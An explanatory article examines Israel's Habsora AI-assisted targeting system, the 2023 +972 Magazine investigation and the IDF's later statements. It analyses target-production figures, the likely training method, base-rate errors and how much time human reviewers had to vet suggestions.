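# The Gospel (Habsora): Israel's AI-assisted targeting system and the 2023 +972 Magazine investigation

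## The investigation and the problem the system was built to solve

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is a computer system that Israeli military intelligence uses to help find places to attack. It combines surveillance data and flags objects, chiefly buildings and other sites, for a human analyst to examine. A flagged object becomes a nominated target only after an analyst identifies it as a target and an authorised intelligence officer approves it. A commander then decides whether to strike. Human Rights Watch (2024) distinguishes Habsora from Lavender, a separate Israeli tool that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The distinction may be less clear in practice. Tal Mimran, a Hebrew University lecturer who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told the American broadcaster NPR that Habsora's suggestions could include individual fighters.

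The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described the system by name on 2 November 2023, almost four weeks into the Gaza war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. It became widely known on 30 November, when +972 Magazine published *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, said the report "stood out" for people in that field. The IDF has still not let any outsider examine its systems (Sylvia, 2025). Public knowledge of Habsora therefore comes from the army's statements, anonymous insiders, and what others infer from the two.

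### Why the air force ran out of targets

An army can attack enemies who reveal themselves, such as a crew firing a rocket, or targets its intelligence staff chose beforehand. Targets chosen beforehand make up the target bank, which Ynetnews' *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* defines as "the list of potential strike targets in the event of a conflict". The Jerusalem Post (2023), whose reporter visited the bank's headquarters before the war, says it usually contains command centres, lookout posts, and places where Hamas or the Lebanese group Hezbollah makes or stores weapons. Shortly before a strike, staff are supposed to check again that the military object is still there and that no civilians have moved in.

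The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, so every entry in the target bank is in effect a claim that a building or site is a military objective. That claim is easy to make for a rocket depot and much harder for an apartment block. +972's sources divided the targets Israel has struck in Gaza into four kinds: ordinary military targets, tunnels, high-rises and public buildings (which they say the army calls "power targets"), and the family homes of suspected militants. Most of the controversy concerns the high-rises and the homes.

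In earlier Gaza wars, the Israeli military used up in days a target bank that had taken years to build. The Jerusalem Post gives two reasons. The air force hit most of the high-quality targets early on, and Hamas and Islamic Jihad moved people and weapons out of their hiding places as soon as the fighting started. Rocket crews kept exposing their positions, but finding a commander's new hiding place took a lot of new intelligence work.

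Intelligence sources who served in those wars told +972 that, at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had no targets of military value left after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. The 2021 strike total is consistent with this, since Israel hit about 1,500 targets in 11 days, or roughly 136 a day. The 2014 total is harder to reconcile. That war lasted 51 days, and the magazine puts the total at between 5,266 and 6,231 targets. Three weeks at the sources' highest rate comes to 4,200, so Israel struck at least a thousand more targets after it had supposedly run out. Ground fighting may have revealed new targets, or the air force may have kept striking targets of little military value, as the phrase "of military value" seems to imply.

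The evidence for 2021 is better, because officers said much the same at the time. As the fighting drew to a close, Zitun reported in *IDF: Most main targets in Gaza have been hit* that Military Intelligence officials considered the Gaza target bank almost depleted. Military Intelligence's Research Division confirmed that the air force had already struck most of the significant targets prepared in advance. During the fighting, its staff had turned to creating new ones with the help of artificial intelligence, by comparing sources and looking for anomalies.

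Another senior officer, quoted in Daily Alert, a digest of the Israeli press, credited a new centre with producing hundreds of fresh targets during the May fighting, which allowed the army "to continue to fight as long as it needs to". Both accounts can be true if the fresh targets were worth less than the old ones. An army short of targets can improve its intelligence or lower its bar for what is worth attacking. The Jerusalem Post was told of a change that involved some of both. In the past, nobody would have followed up a vague report placing a low-level Hamas member near a small "green and orange wall", because the odds of finding him were poor and staff were few. By 2023 the unit had the resources to look. The newspaper acknowledged that this could bring more errors or lower standards, but reported that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever.

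### The Targeting Directorate

When Lt. Gen. Aviv Kochavi became chief of the general staff in early 2019, he ordered the creation of a Targeting Directorate to bring together all the units that acquired targets. English-language reports also call it the Targets Center or the Targets Administrative Division. According to IsraelDefense's *IDF Intelligence Launches New Targeting Center* (2019), Maj. Gen. Tamir Hayman, then head of Military Intelligence, opened its centre at the Glilot base that March, about a month after work began there. Gaza was its first focus. The directorate was meant to raise the rate at which the army acquired targets, and for the first time it would combine Military Intelligence's data science and machine learning for that purpose. Hayman said at the opening that "along with the quantity, our job is to not disappoint in quality".

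*Israel's Targeting AI*, Noah Sylvia's commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, presents the directorate as a direct answer to the shortage: it would fill the target bank before a war so that the air force would not run out of targets a few weeks in. Hayman himself, writing with Kaduri (2023), describes a larger ambition. They place "exposure" of the enemy at the centre of Kochavi's idea of victory, on the reasoning that an army cannot wipe out an enemy it cannot locate. Kochavi's programme therefore strengthened real-time intelligence, along with the air force's stock of bombs and its ability to hit many targets accurately in a short time.

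Software accounts for only part of the change. The Jerusalem Post reports that before 2019, targeting staff worked in scattered units that were not always willing to share information. An officer with a target for the air force might call on a special red telephone, and the person who answered would write the details down by hand and then type them into a different system. The new headquarters put 200 trained targeting staff in one place and sent most of this information electronically.

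Tzachi Davidi (2025), a reserve lieutenant colonel who served in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, begins his account earlier, in a Hebrew essay published by the IDF's own publishing house. In 2010 Kochavi took over Military Intelligence and, drawing on the lessons of the 2006 Lebanon war, pushed it towards supporting ground and air operations. Over the following decade, automatic translation and transcription let analysts who knew no Arabic use raw intercepts. Collectors and analysts then formed joint teams for particular tasks, usually working in the same place. Davidi writes that the teams working on targets and on support for ground manoeuvre got the most attention and money, and that the organisation could measure their success. He does not mention Habsora, but he credits AI with industrialising what he calls the target factory. Because so much changed at once, it is hard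 to attribute any given rise in output to one program.

### Habsora's early record

Unit 8200 developed Habsora, according to posts on the IDF's website cited in Brumfiel's (2023) NPR report, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. Brumfiel adds that one of the earliest mentions of the system concerns a top innovation award it won in 2020.

It is difficult to confirm which system won the award. NPR identifies it as Habsora, which is probably correct. Human Rights Watch also cites articles from 2020 and 2023 on the IDF's website that describe a tool closely resembling Habsora, but only the 2023 article uses the name. The 2024 Israel Defense Prize was a separate, later award. It went to a "Target Factory" project, which Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Prize 2024 Awarded for Groundbreaking Defense Technologies* (2024) describes as a system for planning targets and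 preparing strikes. The ministry's announcement does not mention Habsora.

Habsora's first reported use in war was in May 2021. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, documented what Brumfiel calls one of the system's first trials. The army used Habsora and other AI programs to pick out likely targets such as rocket launchers, including some that moved during the fighting. The trial is usually associated with a figure of 200 targets, but Brumfiel reports in one passage that the system identified around 200 targets and in another that about 200 of the 1,500 targets Israel struck (some 13 per cent) came from it. In either case, most of that war's targets came from elsewhere, and +972's sources said the air force still ran out of worthwhile ones.

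### The investigation as evidence

Abraham's article proposes three causes for the scale of destruction in the war's first weeks: the army had widened its authorisation to bomb non-military targets, had loosened its limits on expected civilian deaths, and was using an AI system to generate more potential targets than ever before. Abraham writes cautiously that these factors "appear to have contributed" to the destruction and have "likely played a role" in one of the deadliest campaigns against Palestinians since 1948. The headline is much blunter and quotes a single former intelligence officer.

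The argument for the third cause begins with the army's earlier shortages of targets, in 2014 and 2021. The IDF Spokesperson reported that the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or nearly 430 a day, at least twice the pace at which it had run out in those years. Yet after almost two months, it still had targets left. Abraham writes that the explanation "may lie" in the IDF's statement of 2 November that Habsora let it produce targets at a fast pace.

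That is a reasonable inference, but other things had changed too. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reported in November 2023 that the directorate had entered the war with several thousand Gaza targets already identified. At 430 a day, 5,000 targets would run out in under two weeks, so the army must have kept finding new ones or counting more things as targets. Abraham's first two causes would increase what counted as a target without any new software, since a looser rule on civilian deaths permits strikes based on files that were previously unusable. Once the ground invasion began, the air force was also bombing in support of troops, who met the enemy directly. And Habsora was already in service in 2021, when the targets ran out in ten days. For it to explain the difference in 2023, it must have improved or spread a great deal in between. That is quite possible, but the article does not compare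 the system before and after.

Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community on condition of anonymity. They included people from military intelligence and the air force who had taken part in operations in Gaza. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that some of the seven had taken part in the current war. Abraham's own description is less specific, and readers have to infer from the quotations which war each source is discussing.

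Most of the sources who discussed power targets were veterans of earlier campaigns, including three who explained the purpose of such strikes from having planned or carried them out. The security official who discussed the homes of junior Hamas members had also worked on previous operations. This official contrasts the rules "in my time" with what the army can do today "to my understanding", which marks the second claim as hearsay. Other testimony clearly concerns the war then under way. One source recounted what a senior intelligence officer told subordinates after 7 October about killing as many Hamas operatives as possible, and described, in the present tense and as "we", strikes based on only a rough phone location. Another said that the number of civilian deaths commanders would accept in an attack on a senior Hamas figure had risen from dozens to hundreds, but the article does not explain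 how that source knew.

The article contains less insider testimony on Habsora than its headline suggests. One former officer spoke of a "mass assassination factory." A source whom Abraham does not describe further said that the system handles more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could. Someone who had worked in the Targeting Directorate, at an unstated time, also compared the work to a factory, but does not mention Habsora in the quoted remarks. Because the article does not number its sources, readers cannot tell how many of the seven had used the system or seen it used.

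Palestinian testimony and records from Gaza make up much of the rest. They are strong evidence of what the bombs hit, who died and whether any warning came. But survivors cannot know how a building got onto a target list, so evidence of the link to Habsora has to come from the insiders and from official statements, including an interview in which Kochavi praised the directorate's output. The IDF Spokesperson did not address the magazine's questions about particular attacks, but said that the army follows international law and strikes only military targets, and that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians.

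Two weeks later, Brumfiel summarised the investigation for NPR as asserting that the army was using the system to manufacture targets so it could continue the bombardment and punish the general population. He added that NPR had not independently verified those claims. His summary is harsher than Abraham's text, which attributes the aim of putting pressure on civilians to the strikes on power targets and mainly describes Habsora as making a very large number of strikes possible. Brumfiel also reported that it was unclear how many targets AI alone was generating and how many of Habsora's suggestions the army had acted on. The IDF did not respond directly to NPR's questions about the system.

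## What it means for the system to produce a target

How many targets Habsora generates depends on whether a building counts as a target when the system suggests it, when it is nominated, or only when a commander approves a strike. The army's statements and the reports that quote them use "target" in more than one of these senses.

### One building, from data to strike

The IDF gives its fullest account of the process in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a web page it first published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026. The page does not show what changed, so the 2024 wording may have been different. At least one phrase on the current page, "the international law definition for a lawful target", seems to date from 2024, because a Washington Post investigation published late that year quoted it from an IDF statement made that summer.

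In an invented example, a four-storey building in Gaza City has a metal workshop on the ground floor and families living above. The army has aerial photographs of lorries unloading pipes there at night, an intercepted call about a delivery, and an informant's old report of a rocket workshop somewhere on the street. Analysts have collected and categorised each item, but the items are in separate datasets and nobody has connected them.

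Habsora combines such datasets and suggests that the analyst focus on physical objects "with greater potential of a military affiliation", as the IDF puts it. The IDF says its tools create no intelligence that an analyst could not otherwise obtain. In the example, the system connects the photographs, the call and the report, which an analyst might have taken weeks to do or might never have done. IDF rules do not allow anyone to treat the building as a target on the basis of the system's suggestion alone.

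Next, an analyst examines the suggestion and the sources behind it. IDF procedure defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A workshop that makes rocket casings would qualify, though from the air it might look identical to one that makes window frames, which would not. The IDF calls this examination independent but requires the analyst to consult further information only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". Under that wording, an analyst could reread the same photographs, call and report without consulting anything else. The Washington Post's sources describe a stricter rule for the older target bank, under which analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources.

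If the analyst concludes that the workshop is a military objective, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve that conclusion before the building becomes a nominated target and can enter the target bank. Five people told the Post that a military lawyer also had to validate a target before it entered the bank. The IDF's page mentions only the officer at this point.

Intelligence staff do not make the separate decision to attack. An unnamed military official described the remaining steps in *'NAZA' documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (Ariel Oseran, i24NEWS, 2026). Operational staff choose the weapon, timing and intended effect. Military lawyers review the plan and can attach conditions or send it back. A commander then weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and approves, restricts or rejects the strike. New surveillance can still stop the attack,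 and a separate unit reviews the result afterwards. In the case of the workshop, planners might choose a smaller bomb or a time when fewer people are upstairs. The commander might also decide that destroying the workshop does not justify killing the families above it, and leave it as a nominated target with no approved strike.

The official set out this sequence to rebut *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's acronym for the collateral damage estimate. The official argued that the film's witnesses had worked only on the initial analysis and could not know what happened later. But The Guardian, which released the film online, says that some of the witnesses took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

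The Post reports that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but that senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation had come from an algorithm or from human sources. One former senior official doubted that even the person preparing the report knew. A commander looking at the workshop's file might therefore have no reason to ask whether software had originally picked out the building.

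### The army's statements side by side

The IDF was advertising Habsora when it described the system on 2 November 2023. The title of its release, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reproduces, offered a glimpse of the IDF's "target factory", and Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"* (2023) quotes the main passage in English. The army's statements of autumn 2026 were responses to the film *NAZA*. They include the IDF Spokesperson's first response and a longer rebuttal, which *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reproduces point by point.

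| Date | Source | Statement | What "target" has to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | IDF release, quoted by Defense Mirror | Automatic tools "produce targets at a fast pace" | A suggestion, or a nominated target that software and analyst produce together |
| 11 September 2026 | IDF Spokesperson | Only humans make decisions on "the selection and approval of strikes" | An approved strike |
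| 24 September 2026 | Unnamed official, paraphrased by Oseran | The army does not use AI to produce lists of targets | A nominated target |
| 1 October 2026 | IDF, quoted by Ben Kimon | AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" | A nominated target or an approved strike |
| 19 October 2026 | IDF web page, updated text | The tools cannot "select or generate targets on their own" | A nominated target |

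The earliest and latest statements are compatible, although the first says that automatic tools produce targets and the last says that they cannot generate them "on their own". The 2023 release goes on to explain that the system "produces a recommendation for the researcher", meaning the analyst. The October 2026 denial rules out software that nominates a target without an analyst, but software could still have first suggested most of the buildings that analysts went on to nominate. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that the army used "target" loosely when promoting the system's speed and strictly when answering accusations.

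The official's remark to Oseran is harder to reconcile with the release. A system that keeps suggesting objects will produce something very like a list, and Human Rights Watch describes Habsora as a tool that generates lists of buildings to attack. The denial is true only if suggestions do not count as targets. However, Oseran is paraphrasing, and the official may have worded it more carefully.

The consistency of the statements does not settle how much an analyst adds between suggestion and nomination. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that a human signature reveals very little when officers approve targets in seconds. This objection concerns practice, while the IDF's page mostly describes the rules.

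The 2023 release also stated a goal, missing from the current page, of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification. In his first commentary for RUSI, Noah Sylvia treats this as a check requiring machine and human to agree before a strike. It could equally be a goal for the developers, who would improve the software until it recommended what a competent analyst would have identified without it.

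An analyst's agreement with Habsora is good evidence that a suggestion is correct only if the analyst reached the same conclusion independently. An analyst could do this by studying the whole street without knowing which building Habsora had flagged, and picking the same one. In the process the IDF describes, though, the analyst starts from the suggestion, and an analyst who accepted every suggestion would also achieve a complete match. Tal Mimran, the former government adviser on targeting, told Brumfiel that analysts under pressure would be more likely to accept the system's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

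### What is known about the method

Two accounts agree on the system's general structure. Mimran told Brumfiel that other AI programs collect and classify intelligence, and that Habsora comes last and makes the recommendation. The Washington Post describes Habsora as software that uses estimates from hundreds of predictive algorithms. Analysts can query it, and it draws on a shared intelligence database known in the army as "the pool".

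The Post's most specific example is an algorithm that developers trained to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried a rocket. The software could also detect tiny changes across years of images that suggested a buried launcher or a new tunnel under farmland. A former military leader who worked on the systems said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

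This is a believable use of image recognition, because what the algorithm looks for leaves a visible trace. But an apartment block looks much the same from outside whether or not a Hamas commander lives there, so the case for attacking it has to rest on other material, such as intercepted calls and phone records. The Post reports that an internal audit found some of the army's Arabic-language systems misunderstood important slang. One person familiar with the work recalled that Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and that the software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit.

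Early reports claimed that Habsora produced finished targets, complete with a collateral damage estimate, and that the analyst merely confirmed them. Sylvia's first RUSI commentary argued that this was unlikely. A single system would have to take in many kinds of data, judge how reliable each item was, combine it all with existing records and write a usable target profile. Commanders would also have to trust the result, and having several people cross-check every target would use up much of the time saved. Sylvia thought it much more likely that the software marked areas of interest and that people then created the targets.

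The Post's later reporting weakens part of that argument. Hundreds of narrow algorithms feeding one program are easier to build than a single system that does everything, and the Post says they produced the coordinates of tunnels and rockets, which are more precise than an area of interest. Sylvia had become less confident by then. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a second commentary from July 2024, acknowledges that reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions, and adds that the sheer number of strikes makes it harder to believe that people were fully creating, or at least thoroughly analysing, each target. Sylvia's original distinction between marking a place and creating a target still holds, and is close to the one the IDF now draws.

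### Lavender and the inference about training

Lavender rates people rather than buildings. The Post reports that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers can raise someone's score. The IDF calls the tool a database, and told the Guardian in April 2024 that it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), an article for the Lieber Institute's *Articles of War*, cites Israeli experts who say Lavender and Habsora are both used at the "very preliminary stages" of creating a target. The two tools may overlap at the family home, since suspicion of a resident can become a reason to flag the house. Evidence about one tool still does not automatically apply to the other. +972 later reported an error rate of about 10 per cent for Lavender, but no comparable figure for Habsora is public.

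The main theory about how Habsora learns is also based on a tool for finding people. In February 2023, the head of AI and data science at Unit 8200 presented a system "for finding new terrorists" that used a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch believes this system was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The group considers it "likely" that Habsora uses the technique too, but acknowledges that less information is available about Habsora and offers no separate evidence that it does.

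A developer would normally train such a program on examples of both kinds, in this case buildings known to be military and buildings known to be civilian. Positive-unlabelled learning needs only the known military ones, along with a large number of buildings that nobody has classified. Most of the unclassified buildings are civilian, but some are military sites that the army has not found. In a common version of the method, the algorithm first learns to distinguish the known sites from everything else. This gives, for each building, the probability that it is already on the list of known sites. A simple correction then turns that into the probability that the building is military:

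P(military) = P(already on the list) ÷ c

Here c is the share of all military sites that the army knows about. If the army knows half of them, a building with a 0.2 probability of being on the list has a 40 per cent chance of being military. If it knows four-fifths, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Nobody can observe c directly, because that would require counting the undiscovered sites. The formula also assumes that the known sites are typical of all sites, but they would tend to be the kind that Israeli surveillance is good at finding.

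When real targets are rare, most of a program's suggestions can be wrong even if the program is fairly accurate. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 buildings have a military use. The program flags 900 of them, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 99,000, which is 4,950 buildings. It classifies about 95 per cent of all buildings correctly, but only 900 of its 5,850 suggestions, or about 15 per cent, are right.

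That might be acceptable for a suggestion, since the analyst's job is to weed out the mistakes, but the analyst has to be very good at it. If analysts keep all 900 real sites and reject nine in ten of the wrong ones, 495 civilian buildings still become nominated targets, more than a third of the total. If they reject only half, nearly three-quarters of the nominated targets are civilian buildings. The developers could instead make the program more selective, so that it flags, say, 600 real sites and 200 civilian buildings. Three-quarters of its suggestions would then be right, but there would be only 800 of them, a drawback for an army trying to refill its target bank.

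The rejected buildings would be valuable for training because they are the ones the software wrongly identified as military. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA) reviewed the 2021 war and found, according to Brumfiel, that the AI had plenty of data on what counted as a target but none on what analysts had rejected, because the military had not collected those cases. This had biased the system's training. JINSA's finding gives Human Rights Watch's theory some indirect support, since positive-unlabelled learning is designed for developers who have confirmed examples but no reliable counterexamples.

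Mimran said that Habsora "imitates" what a group of intelligence officers used to do. A program that learns from officers' past approvals will copy their mistakes along with their good judgements, and without records of the suggestions they rejected, it has little from which to learn when not to suggest a target. Blaise Misztal, JINSA's vice-president for policy, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that the army had "hopefully" fixed the problem in the two years since. Records of rejected suggestions would also show how often analysts disagree with the software, which the army would need to know to judge whether the two were approaching a complete match. i24NEWS reported that, as of December 2026, the military had not yet said how often officers overrode recommendations from its AI tools.

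## The target factory and its production figures

### Kochavi's claims

The best-known figures for the Targeting Directorate's output come from Aviv Kochavi, who ordered its creation. In November 2022, when he was chief of staff, he told a Military Intelligence conference that the army had built almost no new sensors but had connected its existing ones to advanced AI. *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month as it did in a year'*, a report by the Jewish news agency JNS, quotes him as saying that identifying a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two, depending on the arena", though its headline mentions only a month.

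In mid-2023, a few months after leaving the post, Kochavi said in Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says* that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the May 2021 war, he said, the directorate generated 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

Doing a year's work in one or two months is six to twelve times as fast. A rate of 100 targets a day would come to 36,500 a year, or 730 times the earlier 50 a year, but nobody kept that rate up for a year. Over the 11 days of the 2021 war, that rate would have produced about 1,100 new targets, of which the army attacked about 550.

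Figures that The Jerusalem Post (2023) collected on its visit to the target bank help to explain the gap. Before 2019, the unit found and approved 10 targets in 10 days of work, and by 2023 it was approving around 100 in the same time. The older rate of one a day is already about seven times Kochavi's 50 a year, probably because the newspaper's figure includes Lebanon and other fronts as well as Gaza. The rise to ten a day is a tenfold gain, within the range Kochavi gave in 2022. His figure of 100 a day in May 2021 is ten times higher again, but the army reached it during a war. Multiplying the three steps (7.3 × 10 × 10) gives 730. This is partly guesswork, since the newspaper does not say which fronts it counted. If this is roughly right, only a factor of ten reflects a better way of working, and the rest comes from comparing an ordinary year on one front with the busiest days of a war.

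War also makes targets easier to find. A senior intelligence officer quoted by The Times of Israel in November 2023 said that in war "the enemy behaves differently and creates new opportunities". If the earlier figure of 50 a year covered mostly major sites and the 100 a day included rocket crews and low-ranking fighters, the two figures measure different things. The directorate may also have had more people working on targets.

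Kochavi credited the directorate, which he described as "hundreds of officers and soldiers, powered by AI capabilities", and did not mention Habsora. Others have linked his figures to Habsora. The Washington Post introduces the old rate he gave, 50 targets a year, with the words "Before the Gospel", and Marco van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* quotes the same figures and calls Habsora itself a "target factory". +972 Magazine was more careful and presented the figures as a description of the directorate.

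In the same interview, Kochavi said that AI posed "extremely grave risks" and called for strict regulation. He feared that it would replace people in decision-making "without us even realizing", and gave everyday examples such as what people buy and whom they spend time with. He did not apply the warning to targeting staff, although an analyst who accepts one suggestion after another would be a clear case of what he feared.

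### The 200 targets of 2021

Brumfiel's figure of about 200 targets for Habsora in the 2021 war probably comes from a February 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, whom the army identified only as Col. Yoav. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, he said that new digital methods "helped produce 200 new target assets". Ynet reported the same figure after describing a tool that picks out dangerous individuals from a pool of people, and Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) attributes the 200 to that tool. None of these accounts attributes the 200 targets to Habsora. The Washington Post, citing what appears to be the same talk, says that data science helped the army hit 450 targets.

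It is therefore safer to treat the 200 as the output of Unit 8200's data tools in general. Both 200 and 450 could fit within Kochavi's 1,100, which covers everything the directorate generated, with or without much help from software. By his figures, the army generated 100 targets a day in 2021 and struck about 136, which casts doubt on a claim that +972 attributes to the official in charge of the target bank, that the army could now generate targets faster than it attacked them.

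Tal Mimran told Brumfiel that a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Habsora and its associated systems could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. By those figures the software is 50 to 120 times as fast, but they compare finished targets with suggestions. The estimate may not be independent evidence either, because 200 targets in 10 to 12 days is almost exactly the public figure for the 2021 war.

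### "Identified" and "struck" in 2023

In early November 2023, the army announced that it had struck more than 12,000 targets since 7 October. A Ynetnews headline described them as 12,000 targets "identified", but the article itself says that the army had struck them. The Times of Israel reported that the army had identified some 1,200 new targets and struck more than 12,000. An air force statement in Defense Mirror's *Over 12 000 Targets in Gaza Attacked IDF* gives the same two numbers but says that the army had "criminalized" the 1,200. This seems to be a clumsy translation of "incriminate", the army's term for establishing that something is a military target.

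The Washington Post reports that the IDF's release of 2 November credited Habsora with helping to bomb 12,000 targets. If only 1,200 of those were new, Habsora cannot have found most of them during the war, though it may have helped to fill the target bank beforehand.

The daily rate is also uncertain. Ynetnews reported that the directorate was producing about 150 targets a day. The Times of Israel links the 1,200 targets to the ground offensive, which had begun about a week earlier, so the rate would be roughly 170 a day. Defense Mirror's phrase "during the fighting" could instead cover the whole period since 7 October, which would make the rate about 45 a day.

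The army's six-month totals suggest a much lower average rate. IDF's *Operational Targets* (2024) lists about 32,000 targets struck from the air by 2 April 2024, but only a little over 3,600 marked by the target centre during the war. The centre therefore averaged about 20 a day; at 150 a day, it would have marked nearly 27,000. Ynetnews may have been describing an unusually busy period, or counting targets that staff sent straight to troops without recording them in the same way.

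| Source | Period and scope | Targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ynet (Kochavi) | Gaza, "in the past" | 0.14 |
| Brumfiel (Mimran) | 20 officers without AI | 0.17–0.33 |
| The Jerusalem Post | Target bank unit, before 2019 | 1 |
| The Jerusalem Post | Target bank unit, 2023, before the war | 10 |
| Brumfiel (Mimran) | Suggestions from Habsora and related systems | 17–20 |
| Ynet (Kochavi) | Directorate, May 2021 war | 100 |
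| Ynetnews | Directorate, autumn 2023 | 150 |
| IDF | Target centre, October 2023 to April 2024 | 20 |

In both November and April, the newly identified targets came to about a tenth of the number struck. Even with the several thousand targets already in the bank when the war began, the total is still far short of 32,000. The rest presumably came from ground troops and other units, or from repeated strikes that the army counted separately.

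A senior intelligence official's account seems to contradict this. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), the official said that 90 per cent of the targets hit through the combined work of AI and intelligence staff were new ones, generated and struck in real time. Both accounts could be true if that combined work accounted for only a small share of all strikes, or if the army did not count most real-time targets among its 1,200.

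This complicates +972's suggestion that Habsora explains why the army did not run out of targets. Two people familiar with the operation told The Washington Post that the target bank did run low and that the army used Habsora to refill it, quickly generating "hundreds of additional targets". That number is consistent with the army's figure of 1,200. The additional targets would have helped to keep the bombing going, but they would be a small part of a campaign that struck 12,000 targets in its first month.

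### What people meant by a factory

The army used the word "factory" as praise. In its release of 2 November 2023, it described a "target factory" working around the clock, and Kochavi called the directorate a "machine". The Washington Post reported that commanders in Unit 8200 called reorganised divisions "AI factories". Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in 2021 and championed Habsora, had argued in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" that slowed creating targets in wartime. For these officers, a factory meant large and reliable output with less skilled labour for each target.

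A person from the directorate told +972 "It really is like a factory", complaining that staff followed a checklist and had no time to look deeply into a target. A former intelligence officer used the phrase "mass assassination factory" about the output, and said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". The magazine connects the officer's phrase to attacks on the homes of junior Hamas members, and adds that Israel estimated there were 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, all of them marked for death. The phrase is a judgement on the bombing as a whole, and the quotation gives no detail about how the software worked.

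When a former military leader told The Washington Post "This was an AI factory," he was explaining why Israel had missed the signs of the 7 October attack, not describing the production of targets. He blamed a culture that trusted technology over analysts who tried to raise the alarm.

The abstract of *Beyond The Headlines* argues that talk of a "data-driven factory" committing "mass assassinations" rests on misunderstandings, including of how the military functions. That is a fair objection to the idea that software turns data directly into air strikes. It is less convincing against the testimony from the directorate, because the source knew how the military functioned and was describing the people who worked there. The army itself had also chosen the word "factory".

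### Speed, quotas and review

Suchman told Brumfiel that as targeting speeds up, reviewers can exercise less judgement. The production figures show that the labour available for each target has fallen sharply. Mimran's 20 officers would have spent 60 to 120 person-days on each target. The 200 staff whom The Jerusalem Post described in 2023 had about 20 person-days for each. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked in the target factory around the clock early in the war. That allows three person-days per target at 100 targets a day, and two at 150.

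For many buildings, two or three person-days would be enough for a serious check. But not everyone in the factory vetted suggestions, and analysts also had to spend time on those they rejected. If only 100 of the 300 did the vetting, in eight-hour shifts, and they rejected three suggestions for every one they accepted, they would have had about 80 minutes per suggestion to produce 150 targets a day. That is little time for an apartment block, but enough for more than automatic approval. The rate alone therefore does not prove that review was cursory, especially since a system like Habsora is supposed to save time on finding targets, which need not reduce the time spent checking them.

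The evidence that human review was cursory comes from testimony. The source from the directorate told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The former officer who coined the phrase "assassination factory" said that a human eye would go over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". That remark describes what the army permitted, not how long most checks took. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting recommendations from Habsora and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. An intelligence officer told the newspaper that he had seen the army use AI to cut corners. Most specific examples of missing checks concern Lavender, but many of the same analysts vetted recommendations from both tools.

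The remark about quotas may matter more than the remarks about time. If only approved targets count as output, an analyst with three days to examine a building can still do it badly, because rejecting a weak suggestion takes work and adds nothing to the total. The army kept no records of rejected suggestions in 2021, so it would have struggled to reward analysts for rejecting them. But the testimony about quotas comes from one person speaking about an unstated period, and no published document confirms that the directorate set a numerical quota. The source may have been describing an expectation that staff felt rather than a formal rule.

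The Jerusalem Post reported that staff could "incriminate" a target in three minutes instead of 24 hours, and that the IDF believed its standards were higher than ever. The three minutes cannot cover all the work on a target, because one soldier could then have produced the unit's 100 targets for a ten-day period in five hours, and the army would not have needed 200 people. The newspaper attributed the speed to AI laying out the data neatly for analysts, which suggests that most of the time was saved in gathering and connecting information. JNS's *The IDF's meticulous targeting of Hamas in Gaza*, an account favourable to the army, describes incrimination as a check that the target is military, poses a direct threat and can be engaged without harming bystanders. It says that further verification follows and that the whole process takes between a few minutes and an hour.

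How long a check needs to take depends on the target. Ynetnews describes a case in which a sensor detected a Hamas crew about to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli troops, and a jet killed the crew within six minutes. The crew's actions showed that it was a military target, and soldiers could have died if the strike had been delayed. There is no such proof for a family home, so an analyst who spent six minutes checking one would be relying almost entirely on information the software had compiled.

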